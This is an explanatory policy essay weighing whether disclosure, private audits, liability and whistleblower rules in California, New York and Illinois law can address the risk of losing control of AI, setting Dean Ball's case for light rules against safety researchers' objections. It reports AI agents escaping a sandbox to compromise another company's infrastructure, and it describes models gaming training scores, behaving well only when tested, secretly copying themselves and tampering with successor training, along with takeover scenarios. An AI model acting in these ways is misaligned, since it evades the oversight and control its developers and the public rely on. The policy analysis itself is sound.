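# Whether light-touch AI rules can handle the risk of losing control of AI

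## Loss of control and the four light-touch tools

Loss of control occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) system acts outside its developer's or user's direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it. It can be as mild as a software agent breaking out of a test environment until engineers shut it down, or as severe as humanity permanently losing control of its own affairs. Legislators in the United States and Europe have begun to write rules for this risk, but they disagree about how strict the rules should be.

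Many commentators who are optimistic about AI accept a light-touch regime with four tools: developers publish their safety plans (disclosure), private bodies check the developers (private certification), courts make companies pay for harm (liability), and employees who raise an alarm keep their jobs (whistleblower protection). The regime does not require government approval or set mandatory safety standards. Many AI safety researchers doubt that it can cope with a loss of control.

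### Degrees of loss of control

Researchers have not settled on one definition of loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, compared existing definitions and found that they differ on whether people can regain control. In the International AI Safety Report, an expert review, loss of control means that people have no clear path to regaining it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models also covers losses that people could reverse. A 2025 bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a much broader definition, which includes an AI system behaving contrary to its instructions and so might cover an ordinary software fault. The broader definitions have one clear advantage for policy, because they let regulators count the small failures that may come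 before a large one.

To put the cases in order, Stix and colleagues took twelve concrete scenarios from the literature and plotted each on two scales. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. They then proposed three degrees:

- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but people can contain it fairly easily, and the damage stays below the level at which US agencies treat an event as a national one.
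- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. Human extinction is the example they give.

The scheme is rough. Stix and colleagues used economic impact as a proxy for both severity and persistence, on scales they call arbitrary, and they offer the boundaries only as aids to intuition. They left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain for their method, so an outcome in which people survive but never regain control is hard to place. The three categories are still useful in arguments about law, because a rule that handles deviations well may be worthless against a strict loss of control, after which nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit or collect a fine.

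Events that look like deviations, the lower end of the Apollo scale, have already happened. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) reports that in the weeks before 24 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In one case in July, OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

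The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that one of the most powerful AI models will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. New York and Illinois use the same figures. Most deviations would fall far short of these thresholds, but a bounded loss of control could exceed them. All three states' statutes use the phrase "loss of control" without defining it.

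### Misuse, malfunction and misalignment

In a loss of control, nobody chose the harm, or the people who started the AI system can no longer stop it. In misuse, by contrast, a person chooses the harm and the system does what that person wants, such as helping to make a pathogen.

The California Legislature's list of catastrophic risks includes both misuse, such as expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and loss of control, such as a model evading the control of its developer or user. The list also includes cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, which can be either. A criminal may launch an agent against a bank and walk away, or an agent may attack the bank without being told to. The distinction affects which rules are useful. A developer can reduce misuse by screening customers and refusing requests,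 and the police can pursue the person responsible. These steps don't help much when the system itself causes the problem, perhaps inside the company that built it and among staff who mean well.

Some losses of control would begin with a malfunction, such as an error that spreads through connected systems before anyone can intervene. Others would begin with misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

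This can happen without anyone making an obvious mistake. Suppose a parent who wants a child to love reading pays the child a dollar for every finished book, and the child works through the thinnest picture books. The child understood the offer, but the parent paid for finished books rather than a love of reading. Developers face the same difficulty when they train a model by scoring its answers, because the behaviour that earns the highest score may differ from the behaviour they wanted. The child might also pick up a novel when the parent is in the room. Similarly, a model's good behaviour in tests doesn't establish how it will behave elsewhere.

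Stix and colleagues distinguish malfunction from misalignment because fixing one would not fix the other. They argue that malfunctions might still occur occasionally even if researchers solved alignment. They therefore focus on where a company deploys a system, which resources the system can access, and what it has permission to do, all of which people can already manage. For example, a misaligned model that can only answer questions can do far less damage than one that can run code across a company's servers.

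### The four tools

Developers are responsible for publishing their own safety plans. Such a plan is usually called a safety framework, though state legislators call it a frontier AI framework, and it sets out how the developer will assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The duty begins when a company passes a size threshold, and the company must also publish a report on each new model by the day of release. Both duties apply before any harm occurs. In the plan the company describes, among other things, how it decides that a capability is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, whether it uses outside evaluators and how it manages risk from its internal use of its models. It must then follow the plan, but it does not have to meet a safety standard set by anyone else, because the legislators prescribed the headings and left the content to the company. Developers must also disclose certain incidents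 to the state, which happens only after something has gone wrong.

Under private certification, an outside auditor or certifying body examines the developer, either on a fixed schedule or when the developer applies, and can do so before harm occurs. Of the three states, only Illinois makes this compulsory. From 2028, its law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the auditor mainly checks whether the company followed its own standards. A company could therefore pass by faithfully following a weak plan. Some reformers would go further and have government license independent verification organisations, private bodies whose certificate would give a developer a safe harbor,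 meaning legal protection from certain lawsuits.

Under liability law, a company pays damages only after someone has suffered harm, identified the company as responsible, sued it and proved the case, although the prospect of paying should make it more careful beforehand. The new state laws add little to this. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, found that newer state bills left out the developer liability provisions of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Legislators in New York and Illinois declined to create a private right to sue over violations of their acts, and in California only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalties for breaches of the safety-plan and reporting duties. An injured person must rely on ordinary law, such as negligence, which all three acts leave intact.

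The whistleblower rules depend on an employee knowing something and deciding to speak. Employers must not retaliate or use contracts that silence staff. In California and Illinois, the protection applies when the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. Employees are protected even if no harm has occurred yet, so a warning can come in time to prevent it. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, whistleblower channels should bring early warnings out of the organisations closest to the frontier of AI. However, the special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, the legal term for events that a developer must report. Other staff must rely on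 general whistleblower law.

None of the four tools gives a public official the power to stop a model. An official can read what a developer publishes, receive a report or an employee's warning, and go to court for a penalty.

### The law in December 2026

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. She signed an amendment with the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, after the state's House passed it unanimously, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier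 AI Systems* (2026). That act also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its safety framework and audit duties do not apply until January 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). As of December 2026, only the California law is in effect, and none of the three yet requires developers to undergo an audit.

Each state reached its final text after stronger proposals had failed. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. The replacement text (New York State Senate, 2026) contains no such bar. Sponsors of SB 53 and the RAISE Act also tried to require outside evaluation, but neither final text includes it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from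 the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces these changes and concludes that the heaviest proposals failed while more modest ones, close to existing industry practice, became law.

The three acts now share most of their wording. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, called the differences between the New York and California acts minor but meaningful. The comparison below covers the basic terms set out by the California Legislature, the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

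| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Frontier developer | Trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, affiliates included | Same | Same |
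| Safety framework | Large developers write, publish and follow one, and review it yearly | Same, but must describe their practices "in detail" | Same as California, plus a yearly independent audit |
| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from a finding or reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule | 72 hours from reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule |
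| Whistleblower terms | No retaliation against covered safety staff; anonymous internal channel at large developers | None in the act | Same ban and channel as California |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |

A frontier developer is, in general terms, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The three states set the threshold at 10²⁶ (a one followed by 26 zeros) arithmetic operations used to train a model, including later adjustments. They then use revenue to separate large frontier developers from smaller ones. Smaller developers must still report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the civil penalties in the table apply only to large ones. A smaller company that hid an incident would therefore break the law without facing one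 of those fines.

A $1 million penalty is small even for large developers, because it equals at most 0.2 per cent of their annual revenue. The Attorney General can seek a penalty for each violation, so repeated breaches would cost more, but a single fine is unlikely to change a decision about a valuable model. These acts get their legal force more from turning promises into duties than from fines. Brookings observed that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claim to do. A company that abandons its published plan, or misleads the public about following it, can now be taken to court. It can still lawfully weaken the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

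New York and Illinois added a licence-like requirement. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the administrative costs. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, and officials accept it without judging the model's safety, so both regimes remain light-touch. New York's regime has more scope to expand than California's, because a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider further reporting requirements.

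In *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares all three statutes and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) presents the three acts as an apparently deliberate set, with transparency from California, incident reporting and an oversight office from New York, and audits from Illinois. Illinois comes closest to having all four tools on the optimists' list, though it leaves liability to ordinary law. New York's act has no audit duty or whistleblower terms.

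No US federal statute covers this area. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to models before release, according to CSIS. Several bills would go further. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the proposed Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it would displace so much state law. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A power to block models would take federal law beyond the light-touch approach. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible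 Approach*, noted that any bill would have to survive the veto of a president whose administration prefers light rules. If Congress did override state AI laws, the duties in the table could disappear.

### Four hard cases

Four situations put the light-touch tools under the most strain.

- A misaligned system may behave well in front of developers and auditors and differently elsewhere, so that an honest company publishes a reassuring report that is wrong.
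- Internal deployment, the use of a model for real work inside the company that built it, can create danger before any customer or outside evaluator has seen the model.
- A dangerous capability may appear suddenly, between one scheduled assessment and the next.
- A developer may ignore the voluntary incentives, or decide that a fine costs less than caution.

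## The optimists' case for light rules now

Many optimists accept that AI is dangerous in some ways but think stronger rules would be premature. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, has made this case at more length than most. He spent five months in the White House in 2025 as the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In a long interview published in December 2025, he gave his reasons to Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast.

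Ball put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at more than 80 per cent, and he worried that a few enormous companies could leave most people with little economic role. He thought it much less likely that a model would turn against humanity on its own. He argued that an AI seeking power would do better to build a business than to start a war. He also argued that it would take decades to connect AI to enough of the physical world for a violent takeover, since some of today's nuclear submarines will stay in service until the 2050s.

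Both reasons concern the severe end of the scale and have little bearing on events like the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, which happened entirely in software and was not intended by anyone. However, most of Ball's case against stronger rules does not depend on the odds of a takeover. It consists of several arguments that a reader could accept or reject separately.

### Officials do not know which standards would help

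Ball's main example is continual learning, an AI system's ability to learn new skills on the job. Developers might achieve this by giving a model a far larger working memory without changing the model itself. In that case, he told 80,000 Hours, governing it would not be very different from governing today's models. Or they might enable the model to rewrite its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Such a model could change after passing its safety tests, and Ball thought it would need quite different rules. He did not want legislators to write rules that assume either outcome.

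He also thinks policy requires more confidence than private decisions do. He would invest money based on a view of the future that he was 60 or 70 per cent sure of, but would not impose that view on everyone by law.

This is advice to wait for evidence, and Ball has changed his mind on evidence before. He opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, partly because he was less sure than its supporters about the nature of the catastrophic risks. About a month after the bill's last amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason through problems before answering. Ball concluded that superhuman coding or mathematics was in sight. He supported SB 53 the next year, partly for that reason, but also because he had reached a better understanding with people in the AI safety world and preferred its text.

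By February 2026, Ball was more specific about what he opposed. His *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) listed what American law lacked: safety and security standards for frontier models, cybersecurity rules for the companies that train them, and testing requirements for AI systems engineered by other AI systems. He granted that such standards seemed important but did not support imposing them "at this time", because he was "skeptical that policymakers could design any one of these standards effectively". He thought an attempt would probably make safety practices worse, so he considered trusting the companies the best option available.

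In the interview, Ball supported this argument with two examples. One was the European Union's AI Act, which he described as 110 pages telling companies to do a good job with AI without saying what a good job is. The other was a Colorado law on the same model, which legislators kept delaying. Both examples show confusion and delay, but not that the rules made companies less safe, which is the stronger claim he made in February. The argument also works better against detailed technical standards than against simple duties. Ball said he had never been very critical of the shutdown requirement in SB 1047, although it infuriated other opponents of the bill.

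Ball accepts early government action when the government understands a threat well. For example, he approves of official standards for new encryption because quantum computers could break much of today's encryption, and mathematicians can explain why and say what should replace it. He puts parts of biosecurity and cybersecurity in the same class. His disagreement with safety researchers is therefore partly about whether loss of control is understood well enough to justify early action too. It has no agreed definition among researchers or in the state laws, which helps Ball's case.

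### Early rules are hard to undo

Ball's second worry is path dependency, where an early choice narrows the later ones. His example was open-source AI, meaning models anyone can download and run. Such models might stop a few companies from gaining too much power, in which case a law that discouraged them would do lasting harm. They might also be terrible, and Ball said he didn't know which. He concluded that governments could take small steps now but should hold off on large ones.

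The computing threshold in the state laws is a better example than open source because states have already adopted it. SB 1047 had used one too. Ball told 80,000 Hours that he had tried and failed to keep such thresholds out of SB 53, and that people would regret using them. New York and Illinois then adopted the same threshold. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argued that statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models. According to Wiblin's written summary of the interview, Ball would identify those developers by their research and development spending, which companies already track for tax purposes. The state laws already partly target large developers, since their heavier duties also depend on a company's revenue.

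He also fears that other groups would take over a safety regulator for their own ends. He argued that teachers, actors and therapists will want protection from AI and will use any government power they can to get it. He pointed to laws in Nevada and Illinois that stop chatbots from providing mental health services. Those laws show that the pressure is real, but legislators passed them without help from an AI safety agency, so they do not show that such an agency would give in. New York's new oversight office may provide the first evidence of whether one would.

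Wiblin put the opposite view to Ball, that there will never be a calm moment to regulate AI, so legislators might do better to pass something early, watch how it works and amend it each year, much as software companies update their products. Ball answered that the American government is reactive by nature, and that in a democracy it mostly should be. New York rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect, and Colorado has delayed its law more than once, so legislators can evidently retreat from a rule that is not yet in force. It is less clear that they would repeal one after agencies and companies had adapted to it.

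### Better AI will improve the standards

A further reason to wait is that the tools for regulating should improve. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Ball argued that advanced AI would change which standards were technically possible, and that people would want different standards once they understood the technology and the stakes. He also expected AI to do much of the checking of developers' claims, cheaply enough for new companies to afford. In the interview, he said he saw little sense in stretching today's ageing institutions to cover AI if it is going to transform how governments work.

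This argument depends on having enough time, and Ball's own essay raises doubts about how much there will be. The essay is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. In the slow case he described, noticeably better models would arrive every one or two months instead of every three or four. In the fast case, superintelligence would arrive within a few months to a couple of years after automated research began in earnest. He considered both extremes real possibilities but thought something in between was most likely. Officials who waited for better tools might have only a few months to write rules with them, and they would be relying on AI systems from the companies they meant to regulate.

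Ball gave 80,000 Hours some reasons to expect slower AI progress. He thought companies would be short of computer chips for at least five years, people would still have to supply the big research ideas, and each field of research would yield less as the easy discoveries ran out. If he is right, waiting to adopt stricter rules is less risky.

More recently he has sounded less relaxed about the timing. At a Harvard lecture in October 2026, he predicted that AI-related security incidents would get worse over the coming months and years, and that much of frontier AI governance "will be built in a state of crisis", according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). But rules that legislators write in an emergency are unlikely to be the well-informed ones he wants to wait for.

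### Broad controls concentrate power

Ball objects most strongly to the controls that would be needed if an AI takeover were treated as the main threat. To stop anyone from building a dangerous system, he told 80,000 Hours, governments would have to monitor all large-scale computing and license its buyers, treating chips like uranium. That would require global governance and far more surveillance of private life than people are used to. It would also leave the most powerful technology in very few hands, one of the outcomes he fears most.

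Wiblin thought the choice was less stark than that. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at around 10 per cent and thought many moderate measures would reduce it, including research into how models work internally, AI systems that monitor other AI systems, requirements on training data, and transparency. Ball agreed that all of these would be useful in a wide range of futures, but he still thought a true rogue AI would require something like the international nuclear inspectorate. He said that he, too, wanted some sort of supervision of the leading companies.

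Fear of concentrated power is a serious objection to worldwide licensing of computer chips, but a much weaker one to requiring a handful of very large companies to meet a safety standard. Few of the proposals before American legislators have resembled the uranium model.

By mid-2026 Ball was worried about a more immediate problem, government control of frontier AI. The government had begun to arrange tests of new models through the intelligence agencies, and much of the programme was classified. Richmond's *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* reports Ball's warning, made in a podcast interview, that this could lead to the government deciding who gets access to frontier models. He estimated that about 15 people were improvising the policy. The podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* (2026), presents the warning as part of his broader case against leaving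 decisions about frontier AI to a small circle of officials.

The same events can support the opposite conclusion. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote in August that the administration was regularly blocking the release of frontier models on criteria it had not specified. The group wants Congress to set minimum federal standards for every covered developer's safety framework. If officials are already blocking models without a statute, then declining to pass one does not deny them that power. A published standard might even restrain them, because a company could show that it had complied.

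### Existing law already reaches many harms

Ball also argues that existing law already applies to AI companies. In the United States, a provision called Section 230 broadly protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Ball told 80,000 Hours that he did not expect most of the old protections for software companies to cover AI developers, and he noted that courts had not thrown out the first injury lawsuits against them. He likes that judges develop this law case by case, because they can respond to harms that no legislator foresaw. The prospect of paying damages should also push companies towards insurance and better engineering.

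Ball acknowledges that the case for light rules has limits. He thinks AI companies have a responsibility to reduce well-known risks, such as a terrorist using AI to start a pandemic. Some people say the terrorist would be liable, but Ball mocked the idea of suing al-Qaeda afterwards.

In another passage, which Wiblin chose as a highlight, Ball said that government is best placed to handle catastrophic or very unlikely events, and that one could reasonably argue that markets, insurance and liability would not deal with them efficiently. A severe loss of control fits that description, since he thinks it very unlikely and potentially disastrous. His argument from existing law is therefore a good one for ordinary injuries and many deviations, but his own remarks supply much of the case against relying on it for the worst cases.

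### What Ball would not delay

Ball exempts transparency from his advice to wait. His first reason is that the public, civil society and government should know how companies measure and reduce catastrophic risks, and what they find. His second is that a company thinks harder about a plan it has to publish, especially when a court may later use that plan to judge whether the company was at fault. The second reason links transparency to liability, another of the four tools.

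Wiblin had asked about whistleblower protection in the same question, but Ball's answer dealt only with transparency. In his summary, Wiblin grouped the two as measures that help in almost any future, which is the reason for exempting both. This matches a test Ball applied throughout the interview, that a measure is worth adopting now if it would be useful even if AI turns out to be nothing more than very good chatbots. Whistleblower protection passes easily. It doesn't require officials to know what a safe model looks like or create a regulator that could be captured.

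Transparency rules can also be specific. Ball has drafted a model statute that would require a safety framework to define capability thresholds, evaluation methods, staged safeguards and criteria for pausing training or deployment, though the developer would still choose the criteria.

Ball has become more dissatisfied with disclosure alone. In his February essay he accepted that SB 53 and the RAISE Act left the content of safety plans to the companies, but he thought the lack of any way to check that companies followed the plans was a more serious weakness. California's expert advisers had already recommended "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Ball expected the time for independent verification to come within a year or two, and Illinois passed its audit requirement five months after the essay. He wants private bodies to do the checking under government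 oversight. His earlier paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), proposed that developers who opted in to private certification should receive protection from some lawsuits.

Ball therefore accepts all four tools, with limited liability offered in return for certification. He disclosed in the February essay that he was affiliated with Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification organisations. He was also an unpaid adviser to the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, and an adviser with a small shareholding in the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up. All three organisations could gain if governments relied on private audits and insurance.

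On 6 July 2026 Ball joined OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures, a post he announced in *That Untravell'd World* (2026). Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported that he would work on the company's frontier AI policy and internal governance. He made his main arguments against early standards before he took the job, so the job does not explain them. Since July, though, he has spoken as an executive of a company that such standards would bind, even if, as he noted in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), posts on his team's blog carry only their authors' views.

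### Optimists who put institutions first

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) worry less about whether officials can write good standards than about what happens after a powerful model exists. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but each drug must still go through clinical trials that take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to ask how to make the trials faster, rather than conclude, as some people do, that little will change.

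Two of the three had published an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, released by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. There they objected to treating AI as a separate and possibly superintelligent species. Readers often took "normal" to mean unimportant. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it means neither mundane nor predictable. They had already described electricity and the internet as normal technologies in the original essay.

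They want to address risk with a broad set of defences, of which aligning the models is only one. They want resilience, roughly a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, to become the central defence, and they call it the most neglected today. One reason is that they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think no plan should depend on restricting them to a few trusted groups. In their four founding theses, they neither endorse nor reject disclosure, certification, liability or whistleblower protection. They do say that institutions need serious reform, and they grant that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time.

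They also take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. Most existing tests use tasks whose answers a computer can easily check, and AI systems have improved rapidly on those. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI performance on such tasks and on open-ended work. In their first trials, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The researchers plan to repeat the trials as models improve, which would give some early warning if the gap began to close.

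Institutional friction is a good reason to expect AI to change hospitals and law firms slowly. It is less reassuring when a company uses its own model internally, because no hospital or regulator has to approve that use and the staff are eager to adopt it. The case for resilience has a similar limit. Better-defended computer networks would help a great deal with an agent that escapes its sandbox, and they might contain some bounded losses of control, but recovery from a strict loss of control would be impossible.

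Other optimists say less about policy and doubt the danger itself. In his September 2026 essay *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, the writer Michael Lind compared fears of extinction to a pandemic scare. Archer and Suhendra (2026) also reject the idea of rogue AI in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, but they add that AI systems still pose risks. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute is more practical and accepts mandatory disclosure as a starting point.

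People who agree on light rules can disagree about the risk. Some think a loss of control is unlikely, and a run of serious incidents ought to change their minds. Others take the risk seriously but doubt that government can reduce it. More incidents might only convince them that the problem is too hard for officials, so they would need to see a standard that worked before they changed their view. Ball is in the first group on AI takeover but closer to the second on the security failures of 2026, which he expects to get worse.

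## The safety researchers' case that the tools fall short

Most people who want stronger rules accept the four tools but think they are not enough. One is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that transparency laws and similar steps "are not enough", though they had "felt like all that was possible". Anthropic would have to obey any stricter rules, but it might also gain if those rules hampered its rivals. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused the company of seeking stricter rules for that reason.

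The argument behind this view has five premises:

1. The worst losses of control would be irreversible, or would cost more than anyone could pay.
2. The danger can arise before a company releases a model.
3. The developer holds the information and writes its own standard.
4. Voluntary measures bind only the companies that are willing to adopt them.
5. The four tools share these weaknesses, so using them together does not close the gaps.

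The last premise matters most, because four imperfect tools might still be adequate if each made up for the failings of the others.

### Harms that nobody could undo or pay for

In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Christiano helped invent a standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems with their own goals would run the world as people do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would have as little success as a private citizen fighting the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, and said that even if they survived, human self-determination would be over.

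Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" over the three years if companies develop AI as fast as they can. A week later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put it nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent for the next year alone. He also doubted that current risk assessment and governance would notice when things started to go wrong (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He was speaking as a private citizen. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, though he admitted that few people share this view (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

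Some researchers are even more pessimistic. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats loss of control as the default outcome if companies build superintelligence soon, and human extinction as the likely result.

Other experts put the risk far lower. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts about the risk of a catastrophe, caused directly by AI, that would kill more than a tenth of the world's population. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimate as 0.08 per cent by 2030 if AI progresses slowly and 1 per cent if it progresses rapidly. The rapid-progress estimate rises to 10 per cent by 2100. These numbers are not directly comparable with Christiano's, because an AI takeover could kill fewer people, and AI could cause a catastrophe on that scale without taking over. The panel also answered before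 OpenAI's agents escaped in July. Even so, the gap is too wide for differences in wording to explain all of it.

The first premise does not depend on Christiano's odds, however. The same panel's median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within six to twelve months a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over a large share of the computers on the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Few companies could pay for damage on that scale, even though people might recover from it.

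The premise would be false if AI systems stayed too weak or too clumsy to do such damage, or if people could always regain control in time. Skorburg (2026) argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* that today's agents are much more capable than they are reliable, and that this protects people from a sudden takeover for now. He expects the gap to close eventually. Unreliability also protects people less from smaller disasters, because an agent can damage a power grid without carrying out a long plan flawlessly.

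If the premise is true, it weakens liability the most, since the other three tools can work before any harm occurs.

### Danger before release

Apollo Research holds the second premise. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a misaligned model that secretly runs copies of itself inside the company developing it, or tampers with its successor's training. Tests on the finished model would come too late to prevent either. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside companies throughout development, and has been preparing to offer this service.

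The state laws also apply at this stage. Under SB 53, large developers must cover internal use in their published plans and send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments. The premise would be wrong if those duties led someone to catch a problem while the model was still inside the company, or if models became dangerous only once outsiders could use them.

### The developer's information and the developer's standard

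In a November 2025 memo against making SB 53 the federal standard, the advocacy group ARI called the law a good first step but found four things missing:

- **Verification.** The state has no systematic way to check that companies keep their commitments. It must rely on press reports, tips from whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, so ARI expected enforcement only in fairly egregious cases.
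- **Minimum standards.** A company could publish a plan that amounted to doing almost nothing about catastrophic risk. It could also drop a commitment by publishing a new version.
- **Updating.** California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can amend the law, but Congress can take years to change a statute even when everyone agrees that it should.
- **Emergency response.** If a company finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use, SB 53 does not require it to reduce that risk.

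Illinois has since required audits, which will address part of the first complaint but not the second, because a company with a weak plan can still pass. ARI preferred the original text of New York's RAISE Act, which has since been replaced. That text required reasonable safeguards and also barred the riskiest releases.

ARI's point about updating the law starts from the same worry as Dean Ball's argument about path dependency. Ball advises waiting, whereas ARI would let a federal agency adjust which companies the law covers and what they must report. That would make the law easier to correct, but it would also create the kind of regulator that Ball expects interest groups to capture.

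Anthropic accepts much of the third premise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Its published reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

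Two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, show how much outside reviewers depend on the access a company gives them. The first, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but didn't, and it removed nothing. For the second, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also received extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders with only the public report would have found it much harder to raise that doubt.

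The third premise would no longer hold if outsiders knew about as much as the developer and someone other than the developer set the standard. Anthropic has begun to give a METR team access like that of its own employees, which may meet the first condition at one company. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, asks that evaluators control what they publish, have no other significant business with the company and take no payment that depends on their findings. Even if Anthropic gave access on those terms, it would still write its own thresholds, so the second condition would not be met.

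### Companies that are not willing

Parts of the light-touch regime are compulsory, so the fourth premise needs careful wording. But large developers can still choose how strict to make their plans and, outside Illinois, whether to hire an auditor.

A company that chooses a strict plan may fall behind one that does not. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies described intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone. Amodei judged similarly when he promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and called on governments to require the same of other companies. OpenAI then made its own arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers them weaker than OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

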